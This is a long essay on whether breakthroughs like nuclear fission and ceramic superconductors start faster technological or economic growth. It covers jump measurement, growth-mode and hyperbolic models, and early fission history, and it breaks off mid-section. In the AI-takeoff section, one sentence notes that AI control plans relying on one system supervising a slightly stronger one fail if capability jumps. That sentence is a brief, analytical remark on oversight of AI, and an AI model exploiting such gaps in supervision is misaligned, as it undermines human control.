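# Do radical technological breakthroughs start faster growth? Nuclear fission, ceramic superconductors and hedging against fast AI progress

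## What the claim says and how a jump is measured

Most technologies improve in small steps, but a few have jumped in performance. Writers on technological progress most often discuss two of these jumps, the nuclear weapons of 1945 and the ceramic superconductors of 1986 and 1987.

Until 1945 every explosive released chemical energy. Explosives are often compared by their relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that would do the same work as one unit of mass of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives rose from a factor of around 0.5 to around 2. The first nuclear weapons, which released energy by fission (the splitting of atomic nuclei), had a factor of around 4,500. These figures come from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), which summarizes several years' work at AI Impacts, a research project that collected cases of abrupt progress to help people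 reason about artificial intelligence.

A superconductor conducts electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature, called its critical temperature. Physicists found the first one in 1911: mercury, with a critical temperature of 4.2 kelvin (4.2 degrees above absolute zero). The highest known critical temperature rose slowly over the next 75 years. In 1986 researchers found superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in a ceramic, a surprising material for a superconductor, and a year later they found a related ceramic with a critical temperature above 90 kelvin.

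### Three claims in one

From cases like these some writers draw a general lesson, that radical breakthroughs start faster growth. The lesson runs together three claims:

1. Jumps in a technology come from fundamental breakthroughs, meaning the discovery of a phenomenon, principle or class of materials that earlier methods did not use.
2. A jump marks the start of a faster rate of improvement in that technology.
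3. A faster rate in one technology can lift the growth of a whole economy.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two, and each needs its own evidence.

Testing whether breakthroughs cause jumps requires a list of jumps with their causes and a list of breakthroughs with what followed them. Two famous cases in which a breakthrough and a jump came together are not enough. Grace noticed that fission and the ceramics both involved an advance in very basic science, but she was unsure whether such advances make jumps likely or whether there have been so many that a few would coincide with jumps by chance. She roughly counted about 70 comparable discoveries in the twentieth century. Penicillin was one of them, and AI Impacts found no jump that it caused.

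Some jumps happen without an obvious breakthrough. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but those gains entered the transatlantic record all at once, when a plane could cover the roughly 1,600 miles. Spending may also cause jumps. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the United States spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on the bomb within a few years of physicists' coming to think it plausible. The discovery may have drawn in the money, so the two causes are hard to separate.

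Testing whether a breakthrough starts faster growth requires data from after the jump and a decision about how long the faster growth must last. Explosives kept improving after 1945, and by 1960 the best was 5 million times as potent as TNT, according to Grace (2015) in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. For superconductors, the answer depends on where the measurement period ends. The record temperature rose sharply in the late 1980s, but the record at ordinary pressure later went unbroken for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*.

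Testing the claim about whole economies requires data on output before and after the breakthrough, the share of the economy that uses the technology, and the technology's effect on costs. Most candidates affect too little of the economy to raise its growth rate much at first. If an industry makes up 1% of output and its growth rises from 2% to 12% a year, the whole economy initially grows only about a tenth of a percentage point faster. To have a larger effect, the industry must become a much bigger part of the economy or speed up growth in other industries. Farming and industry plainly had effects of this kind, and the economist Robin Hanson treats each as the start of a new growth mode, a long period in which an economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate.

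### Growth rates, jumps and changes of rate

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase over a period as a share of its level at the start. An economy that goes from 100 to 102 in a year has grown by 2%. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double if its growth rate stays constant. It is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate, or 35 years at 2% and ten years at 7%.

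Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year, so its growth rate falls as it gets bigger. Under exponential growth, the growth rate and doubling time stay constant. The formula for exponential growth is *x*(*t*) = *x*₀*e*^(*rt*), where *r* is the growth rate and the doubling time is (ln 2)/*r*.

Under hyperbolic growth, a quantity's growth rate rises with its size. The simplest case is *x*(*t*) = *C*/(*T* − *t*), where *C* and *T* are constants. The growth rate is then *x*/*C*, so doubling the quantity doubles its growth rate, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next ones take 10, 5 and 2.5, and the formula reaches infinity after 40 years. No real quantity can do that, so some constraint has to slow the growth first.

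A jump is an advance that puts a measure far above the extrapolation of its past trend. A change of rate is a lasting rise in the speed at which a measure improves, with or without a jump. Together they allow four paths. Picture a graph with time along the bottom and a rising straight line:

- On the steady path the line simply runs on. Particle accelerators came close to this: their energies rose fairly smoothly for decades.
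- With a jump only, the line breaks off and resumes higher up at the old slope. The nearest real cases are messier. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for some forty years.
- With a change of rate only, the line has a corner in it but no gap. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, yet no single record stood ten years ahead of the linear trend across all records.
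- With both, the line breaks off and resumes higher and steeper. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend, and annual progress went from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

The figures for cars and jets come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project last updated substantially in 2020.

Statisticians have a standard equation for the same four paths, which *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* applies to 190 published series:

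*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*D* + *β*₃(*t* − *T*)*D* + *ε*

Here *Y* is the measure at time *t*, *T* is the moment of the interruption, *D* is 0 before it and 1 after it, and *ε* is noise. The old trend has slope *β*₁, the size of the jump is *β*₂, and the change of slope is *β*₃. On the steady path, *β*₂ and *β*₃ are both zero. If the trend looks exponential, *Y* can be the logarithm of the measure instead.

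Usage in the literature is looser than this. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, for instance, uses "discontinuous" for both a jump in what AI can do and an abrupt change in how fast it improves. Readers therefore have to check which of the two each author means.

### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of previous progress, because jumps in different units, such as kelvins and tons of ship, can't be compared directly. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the gain since the last data point by the past annual rate of progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed.

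In an invented example, the brightest lamp on sale reached 100 units in 1900 and 200 in 1950, a rise of 2 units a year. In 1951 a new lamp reached 250. The gain of 50 units equals 25 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the one year that had passed gives a jump of 24 years. If the record had stayed at 200 until 1975 and then risen to 250, the jump would be zero, because the new lamp would only have caught up with the trend.

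AI Impacts reports any jump of at least ten years, and calls a jump large if it is a hundred years or more. It counts a jump as "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

The size of the jump depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the past data. A straight line, an exponential curve and a hyperbola all fit two data points equally well. The table gives the jump under each curve for the 250-unit lamp and for a 6,400-unit lamp.

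| Reading of the trend from 1900 to 1950 | Jump to 250 in 1951 | Jump to 6,400 in 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 units more each year | 24 years | 3,099 years |
| Exponential, doubling every 50 years | 15 years | 249 years |
| Hyperbolic, infinite in the year 2000 | 9 years | 47 years |

If the past trend is read as hyperbolic, the lamp of 250 units is less than ten years early, so it is not listed. The curve reaches infinity in 2000, so no lamp, however bright, could be more than 49 years early.

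The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends on the trend used for comparison. Grace put the ship about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the sizes of British warships, which she used to represent ships in general, had been rising along something closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The nuclear jump stays large under all the trends AI Impacts tried. Treating the history of explosives as exponential gives a jump of about 7,000 years, and the alternatives all gave more than 3,000.

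Its researchers generally assume a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly have another shape, and they lean towards exponential in doubtful cases. This convention is sensible, but other choices are possible.

Sparse data can also make a change in the rate of progress look like a jump, which makes it harder to tell whether jumps start faster growth. Suppose that no lamp makes a sudden leap, but that from 1950 onwards lamps improve by 12 units a year instead of 2. If the next data point is from 1955, it shows a gain of 60 units. At the old rate, that is 30 years of progress in five, so the gain counts as a jump of 25 years.

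AI Impacts recognises a new, faster trend only at the third point, after two jumps in a row, so it will often record one or two jumps when the rate changes. This method may partly explain why Grace found that sharp changes of rate nearly always coincided with jumps (in 14 of the 15 trends that had such changes). She called this a quick observation that needed checking.

Finally, a technology can jump on one measure but not on another. If the lamp of 250 units costs 25% more than its predecessor, brightness per dollar is unchanged. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was an enormous jump for short messages, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

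The nuclear bomb was thousands of times as powerful per kilogram as anything before it. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. An early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500, both in 2014 dollars. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price excludes the other costs of a conventional bomb and the nuclear figure excludes development costs.

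Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, guessed that progress is generally smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements there and find many small ones. She added that the bomb might be an exception, because one plane can deliver it, whereas delivering the same power in small bombs takes many planes and crews. The cost of the whole operation may therefore have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive. For the claim about whole economies, cost surely matters more than weight, and the jump from nuclear weapons, the most famous of all, is hardest to find in measures of cost.

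### Why the question matters for AI

Forecasters can estimate when AI will reach some level of ability by measuring how fast it has been improving and how far it still has to go. These measurements are much less useful for predicting timing if progress is abrupt and uneven. Grace (2015) gave this as the main reason to study jumps when AI Impacts began its list of cases.

In the lamp example, a forecaster in 1950 who extends the linear trend will expect 300 units in 2000 and 400 in 2050. If the jump of 1951 occurs and the old rate then resumes, the lamps reach both levels 24 years early. If the rate instead changes to 12 units a year, they reach 300 in 1958 and 400 in 1967, about 42 and 83 years early. The error from a jump is the same for every later date, while the error from a change of rate grows with the length of the forecast.

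On the other hand, a jump may give people nothing to watch while it happens, unlike a change of rate. *takes on takeoff* finds jumps concerning because, among other reasons, they leave less time after a warning. It also says that some plans for keeping AI under control have one system supervise a slightly more capable one, which works only if the step between them is small.

Progress can be fast without jumps. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, without a jump.

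Whether AI could put the whole economy on a new path, or only move it further along an old one, depends on the choice of curve, as with the lamps. World output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, according to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*. One can read that record as a single accelerating trend or as long stretches of slow growth that the industrial revolution ended. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in the essay, takes the first view and expects AI to be one more, faster step along the hyperbola.

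## Farming, industry and the idea of growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned the idea of growth modes into a mathematical model and fitted it to estimates of world output over two million years. He kept revising the paper until December 2000.

Nobody measured output for nearly all of that time. Hanson took most of his figures from the economist Brad De Long, who had derived them from population estimates. Output can be estimated this way because early economies seem to have been Malthusian, meaning that better technology fed more people without making them richer for long. Income per person stayed near subsistence, so total output grew about as fast as the population. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two other population estimates, ten thousand people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000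 BC. The finished series had 54 points.

### Hanson's model

The simpler version of the model adds up several exponential curves:

*Y*(*t*) = *A*₁2^(*t*/*τ*₁) + *A*₂2^(*t*/*τ*₂) + …

Each term represents one part of the economy, with a starting size (*A*) and a doubling time (*τ*). A part that starts tiny but grows fast makes almost no difference for a long time. Eventually it overtakes the rest, and the whole economy then grows at its rate.

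Hanson's four-term model had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But one term, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no familiar stage of history. He thought this term appeared only because a plain sum could not reproduce the slow transition from farming to industry.

His preferred version lets the speed of each passage vary. It combines the old mode *x* and the new mode *y* in what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

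*Y* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. With a higher *a*, the new mode mostly replaces the old one, and the change is sharp. With an *a* close to zero, the two modes complement each other, and the change is gradual. Three terms now fitted the series with an average error of 1.7%, using as many free parameters as before. The table gives the results from the May 2000 version.

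| Mode | Doubling time and start of dominance, plain sum | Doubling time and start of dominance, CES |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years, from 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years, from 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years, from 4700 BC | 909 years, from 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years, from 1730 | (none) |
| Industry | 15 years, from 1903 | 6.3 years, from 2020 |

Hanson estimated an *a* of 2.4 for the change to farming, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. He estimated only 0.094 for the change to industry. In the CES form, the overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight rises over time. With Hanson's numbers, the weight of farming goes from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three doublings of the farming mode. The weight of industry takes about 430 years to do the same, or nearly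 seventy doublings of the industrial mode, and on this reading the industrial revolution is only half over.

### Extrapolating to a fourth mode

Hanson then asked how fast another mode would be if it sped up growth by as much as earlier ones had. In the CES version, the doubling time fell by a factor of 246 from hunting to farming and by a factor of 144 from farming to industry. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives 9 days and 16 days. Hanson also used a comparison from before human history, when the size of the largest animal brains doubled about every 34 million years, 152 times as slowly as the hunting economy. Dividing 6.3 years by 152 gives 15 days. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days might appear within a century.

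Past speed-ups are only weak evidence for the range from 9 to 16 days. If every speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution, the next one has a one in three chance of falling between two earlier ones, and a one in two chance of falling between the smallest and largest of three. So even on Hanson's assumptions, the range has at best an even chance of containing the next doubling time. The third comparison is also doubtful, because brain size is not a kind of output.

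The forecast depends even more on the choice of model than on the small sample. The plain sum, which fits the past almost as well, gives a doubling time for the next growth mode of between about three weeks and four years.

Dates are even harder to estimate. World output doubled about 8.9 times under hunting, 7.6 times under farming, and more than 9.2 times so far under industry. By that count, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. When Hanson instead counted how many times each mode itself doubled while it dominated, he got 2067 and 2075. When he refitted the CES version to data ending in 1900, the doubling time of industry hardly changed, but the date at which industry would dominate moved from 2020 to about 2060.

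The two or three past transitions show that economic growth can speed up enormously. Someone who had extended the trend of the farming era would have badly underestimated growth in the nineteenth century. But these transitions don't show that another speed-up is coming, since growth may instead be close to its limits, as Hanson acknowledged.

### One accelerating curve

The rival account has no separate modes. It uses a single equation for the whole of history:

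d*y*/d*t* = *a*·*y*^(1+*b*)

Here *y* is population or output, and *a* is now just a constant. The growth rate is *a*·*y*^*b*. If *b* is zero, growth is exponential, and if *b* is 1, the curve is the hyperbola of the previous section. For any *b* above zero, the solution is

*y*(*t*) = (*y*₀^(−*b*) − *abt*)^(−1/*b*)

The bracket shrinks by the same amount each year. When it reaches zero, *y* is infinite, and this happens after

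*T* = 1/(*a*·*b*·*y*₀^*b*) = 1/(*b*·*r*₀)

where *r*₀ is the growth rate at the start. An economy that grows by 2% a year therefore has 50 years left if *b* is 1, and 100 years if *b* is 0.5. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the curve in 1993. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so one inventor can raise the productivity of the whole world. A population twice as large has twice as many potential inventors, and its technology improves about twice as fast. In a Malthusian economy better technology turns into more people, so the population also grows twice as fast, which matches the equation with *b* equal to 1. Kremer put *b* at 1.22, based on population estimates covering a million years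 up to 1960.

He had separate evidence from geography. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. By about 1500 the largest of them, in Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. There are only four cases, and the regions differed in plants, animals and climate as well as population. But this evidence doesn't depend on guesses about how fast the ancient world population grew.

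*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) adds random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century changes the path of output in all later ones. David Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used data on world output since 10,000 BC to estimate *b* at 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Most of the real data points fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions.

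*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) shows twenty simulated histories that all start from the output of 10,000 BC. Output reaches infinity by 3000 BC in one of them, and in others it still has not done so by AD 5000. When the model starts from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047 in the median case, give or take 16 years. Roodman took the result as a sign that growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, though he did not expect infinite output. He considered both another growth explosion, most plausibly through AI, and a collapse possible.

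### Why the same data fit both

The two accounts are more similar than they look. If the economy's growth rate is plotted against its size, with both on logarithmic scales, the single-curve account gives a straight line rising with slope *b*, while the growth-mode account gives a staircase that is flat while a mode lasts and steep when a new one takes over.

In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting before the growth rate rose by the equivalent of 7.9 doublings. Under farming, output doubled 7.6 times before the growth rate rose by the equivalent of 7.2. On average, the growth rate rose by about 0.9 doublings for each doubling of output, which is close to Kremer's model, where growth accelerates smoothly. As Roodman pointed out, if such jumps continued without end, each mode would last a small fraction of the time of the one before, and output would again reach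 infinity at a finite date.

The choice of time scale also affects how the data look. Roodman's best-known graph spaces 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 equally, so the nine centuries from 1047 to 1947 get as much room as the nine thousand years before them. The farming and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. On a graph with ordinary years along the bottom, the same data look almost flat until the last few centuries and then rise steeply.

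Distinguishing separate growth modes from one continuously accelerating curve takes several reliable data points within a single mode. The best data are the most recent. Roodman, who set out to model growth as a single curve, tested his model by fitting it only to the data up to a given date and comparing its predictions for the next date with the actual output. When the model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when the model was fitted to all the earlier points. These three results led Roodman to conclude that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which counts in favour of a change of mode.

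### How good are the early figures?

Both sides rely on very poor data for anything before about 1500. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six long-run population datasets, all of which rest on what it calls "educated guess-work". Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplied most of the ancient figures for Kremer, De Long and Roodman, wrote of their numbers: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." One database that Roodman consulted gives uncertainties of plus or minus 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

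Estimates of income are no more certain. De Long's method implies that income per person rose by about a fifth between AD 1 and 1000, while the later estimates of Angus Maddison, the standard source for early output, show it falling slightly. Roodman also found an apparent arithmetic error behind one of Hanson's two data points for early hunters. The original source gives a population of half a million, but its figures for land area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. If the larger number were right, there would have been more people in 750,000 BC than in 10,000 BC, and so no steady growth under hunting. If the density was the mistake, Hanson's estimate may still be right.

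The most sustained criticism is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found almost no support for it beyond the acceleration of the last few centuries, which a single transition would explain at least as well. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The better archaeological datasets were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He also thought that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of innovation in growth before modern times.

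Paul Christiano, who favours the single curve, replied in the comments that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are indeed too noisy to use. Growth looks faster in those centuries than in the ten thousand years before, but an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 could change that, and the real error may be larger. He did not accept that this supports the growth modes, because three separate exponentials need more parameters than one curve, and growth after 1500 rose over several centuries instead of switching from one steady rate to another. He thinks people take the modes seriously mainly because they already see the two revolutions as sudden, an impression he also considers guesswork.

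Christiano is right that bad data is not evidence for growth modes. But discarding it also removes most of the support for an accelerating curve spanning ten thousand years, leaving a well-attested acceleration since about 1500. Holden Karnofsky, who relied on the accelerating curve in his own essays, judged in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the past fits it reasonably but ambiguously.

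The poor data can settle little, because projections from different periods give very different dates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extends the growth curve from different stretches of De Long's series. The curve based on growth between about AD 1 and 500 reaches infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, while the one based on growth between 500 and 1000 reaches it around 2100.

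### Growth since about 1960

The recent figures are reliable, and they fit neither account. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Maddison estimates that world output grew by about 5% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by about 3% a year over the next 25 years. Output then doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year.

On the single curve, a larger economy should grow faster. If *b* is 0.55 and the curve reaches infinity in 28 years, as in Roodman's median case from 2019, the formula for *T* gives a growth rate of about 6.5%, far above the actual rate. Roodman's own test shows the same problem, with four low readings in a row since 1990.

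Hanson's preferred model does no better. It predicts that the world economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, so output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. A mode with a constant growth rate would not explain the growth peak of the 1950s and 1960s either. Part of that peak came from poorer countries catching up with richer ones, which can raise world growth for a few decades without any change in the most advanced economies.

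In those economies, growth has been steady. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness. For most of history, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. During the demographic transition, families had fewer children as they grew richer. Higher output then stopped increasing the population, which broke the loop that had driven the acceleration.

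This seems to be the best explanation available, but it is incomplete. A growing population could keep ideas and output per person growing at a steady rate. However, population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and growth in output per person did not slow to match. Roodman knew of no theory that explains steady growth as simply as Kremer's explains acceleration.

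In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon rejects exponential growth even within a mode. He found that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth slowly falls. For the distant past, his model keeps the idea of occasional changes of rate but suggests straight-line growth between them, with a larger yearly gain after each break.

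### Did a breakthrough start farming?

If growth modes are real, something must have started them, possibly a fundamental breakthrough. This is harder to judge for farming than for industry, because farming began before writing.

Farming began slowly. People in the Near East were sowing wild cereals more than ten thousand years ago, and archaeological finds suggest that domesticated wheat, whose ears keep their grain until harvest, took a thousand years or more to displace the wild kind. People in China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea domesticated other plants without contact with the Near East. Since so many groups discovered farming separately within a few thousand years, lack of the idea was probably not what had held it back. Foragers who lived off wild plants would have known that seeds grow. These regions all had a warmer and steadier climate after the ice age, which may have let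 farming support people in places where it had failed before.

Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy passes a threshold of size, density or technology, and that someone will find the new mode fairly soon after that. If so, a breakthrough is necessary, but the timing depends mostly on when the economy passes the threshold.

The best evidence for an abrupt change is in the growth figures. AI Impacts found that estimated world output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, while every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. Archaeologists also use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough guide to population, and these counts show bursts of rapid growth at different times in different regions. Christiano doubted this method because people who settle down leave different remains, even if their population hasn't grown.

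However, world output can rise sharply without a sudden invention. If farmers produce 5% of output and their production doubles every 909 years, while the rest hardly grows, they need about 3,900 years to produce as much as everyone else. That is roughly the time between early farming in the Near East and Hanson's date for farming taking over. For most of that period, the change would have been hard to see in total output.

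### Steam and the start of industry

If a breakthrough in one technology can start a new growth mode, the steam engine should be the clearest example, since it is the obvious breakthrough behind industry. Thomas Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting in a 2004 paper to measure steam's contribution to British growth. The method adds the effect of having more steam engines per worker to the effect of better engines, weighting each by its share in the economy. Between 1760 and 1830, steam added only about a hundredth of a percentage point a year to the growth of output per worker. Between 1830 and 1870, it added about 0.3 points a year. The effect peaked roughly a century after Watt's invention, when high-pressure engines had become common and railways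 had spread.

Growth accounting may understate steam's early effect, since it has no good way to count the coal that miners could reach only when an engine kept the pit dry, or the skills that engineers gained by building engines. But steam's direct contribution before 1830 was so small that these indirect effects would have to be many times larger to explain the start of faster growth. Steam did eventually boost a whole economy, which is evidence that a breakthrough can, but it took several generations and many successive improvements.

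Historians have therefore looked for causes behind the machines. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, stresses useful knowledge. *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth* (Naudé, 2026) summarises his argument that Europeans came to believe science could improve daily life, that societies and cheap printing spread what they learned, and that science and technology then improved each other. Mokyr calls this the Industrial Enlightenment, and Britain was its centre.

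Hanson's paper contains some of the best numbers supporting Mokyr's account. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. If a new growth mode begins as something small that already grows at the mode's later rate, organised knowledge is a good candidate for the start of industrial growth. But the spinning machines of the 1760s owed little to formal science. Wim Naudé, an economist who finds Mokyr's account useful, objects that it gives too little weight to expropriation in starting the industrial revolution.

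Other economists explain growth by institutions. In 2005 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson compared the countries that traded across the Atlantic after 1500. Britain and the Netherlands, where merchants could restrain the crown, grew much more than Spain and Portugal, where they could not. This is good evidence that institutions affect growth, but it doesn't explain why industry began in Britain, since the Dutch had similar institutions earlier and were richer for a long time.

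Robert Allen's explanation is that British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour by burning coal or using more equipment was worth building in Britain and often nowhere else. In 2009 he calculated that buying a spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning several threads at once, returned about 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France. That would explain why English inventors developed the jenny and why French manufacturers were slow to adopt it. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have since found that English hand spinners, the workers whom the jenny replaced, earned much less than Allen assumed, which weakens his best example.

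These explanations can be combined. Allen's prices help explain where the first machines appeared, while Mokyr's useful knowledge better explains why growth continued when earlier bursts, such as the Dutch one, had faded. No single discovery starts the new mode in either account. Watt's engine was at first one product of a society that was already inventing more than before, and it became an important cause of growth only after 1830.

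## Nuclear fission: from discovery to bomb

Nuclear fission went from a puzzling laboratory result in December 1938 to a working bomb in July 1945, while the steam engine took more than a century to have its full effect on the British economy. But physicists had known since 1903 that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy. For most of the period between 1903 and the bomb, they had good reasons to think that nobody could release this energy on demand, and those reasons stopped applying one at a time.

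### What physicists knew before 1938

Radioactive atoms throw out fast particles as they turn into atoms of other elements. In *Radioactive Change* (1903), the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy estimated the energy this releases by multiplying the energy of one particle by the number of atoms in a gram of radium. They knew of five successive changes, each producing at least one particle, so a gram of radium had to release at least 100 million calories in all. Hydrogen burning in oxygen, the most energetic chemical reaction for its weight, releases about 4,000 calories per gram of water formed. Radioactive change therefore released at least 20,000 times as much energy per gram as any chemical reaction, and perhaps a million times as much.

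They also doubted that radium was special. Radioactive elements behave like ordinary ones in chemical reactions, so ordinary atoms presumably hold similar amounts of energy but never release it.

The gap between nuclear and chemical energy was thus in print 42 years before the first bomb, but nobody could control the release of nuclear energy. Rutherford and Soddy estimated that a gram of radium gave off about 15,000 calories a year, enough to boil a small cup of water, and would keep giving off energy for thousands of years. In 1923 a reporter asked Rutherford whether the atom might one day do people's work for them. According to the newspaper article *The Power of the Atom*, he doubted that anyone could control it well enough for that.

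In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released much more energy than the proton had carried. But far fewer than one proton in a million caused a split, because protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other. The machine therefore used vastly more energy than the splits released.

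Rutherford had this in mind when he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933 that hopes of getting useful energy by splitting atoms were "moonshine". Newspapers as far away as New Zealand reported the remark, including the Evening Star in *Marsh of Science* (1933). It later became a standard example of an expert's bad prediction, but *Advent calendar #23* (2011), on the physics blog Backreaction, points out that it was reasonable in context because proton beams were a hopeless source of power.

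Rutherford may not have believed his own dismissal. The historian John Jenkin, quoted by Backreaction, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played the idea down to delay a terrible weapon for as long as possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's theory is hard to test, since Rutherford would have said much the same in public whether or not he believed it. Anyone who relied on his public statements would have concluded that useful nuclear energy was out of reach.

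The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, did not accept this. According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, he was waiting for a traffic light on Southampton Row that autumn when he thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and the reaction would spread by itself.

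Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know of any element that behaved in this way. He suspected several, including beryllium and indium, but none worked. On 21 December 1938, unaware that two chemists in Berlin had just split the element he needed, he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent no longer seemed worth keeping.

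### How a chain reaction works

Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor, *k*. This is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If a reaction starts with *N*₀ neutrons, then after *n* generations there are

*N* = *N*₀*k*^*n*

If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and *k* is 0.9, only about 5 are left after 50 generations. If *k* is exactly 1, there are still 1,000, and if it is 1.1, there are about 117,000. So a reaction dies out when *k* is below the threshold of 1 and grows until something stops it when *k* is above 1.

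In a reaction below the threshold, each starting neutron leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, counting itself. That is 10 if *k* is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. Researchers can therefore measure how close they are to the threshold without crossing it.

In a lump of uranium, *k* is the number of neutrons that each fission releases multiplied by the share of them that cause another fission. The other neutrons escape through the surface or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. A material's critical mass is the smallest amount of it that can bring *k* to 1. Some materials have no critical mass, because even in an infinitely large lump, too many neutrons are absorbed without causing fission.

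### From fission to Trinity

Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. That year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and produced several new kinds of radioactivity, which they attributed to elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack objected that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. Almost nobody followed this up, because every nuclear reaction known at the time had removed only small fragments from the nucleus.

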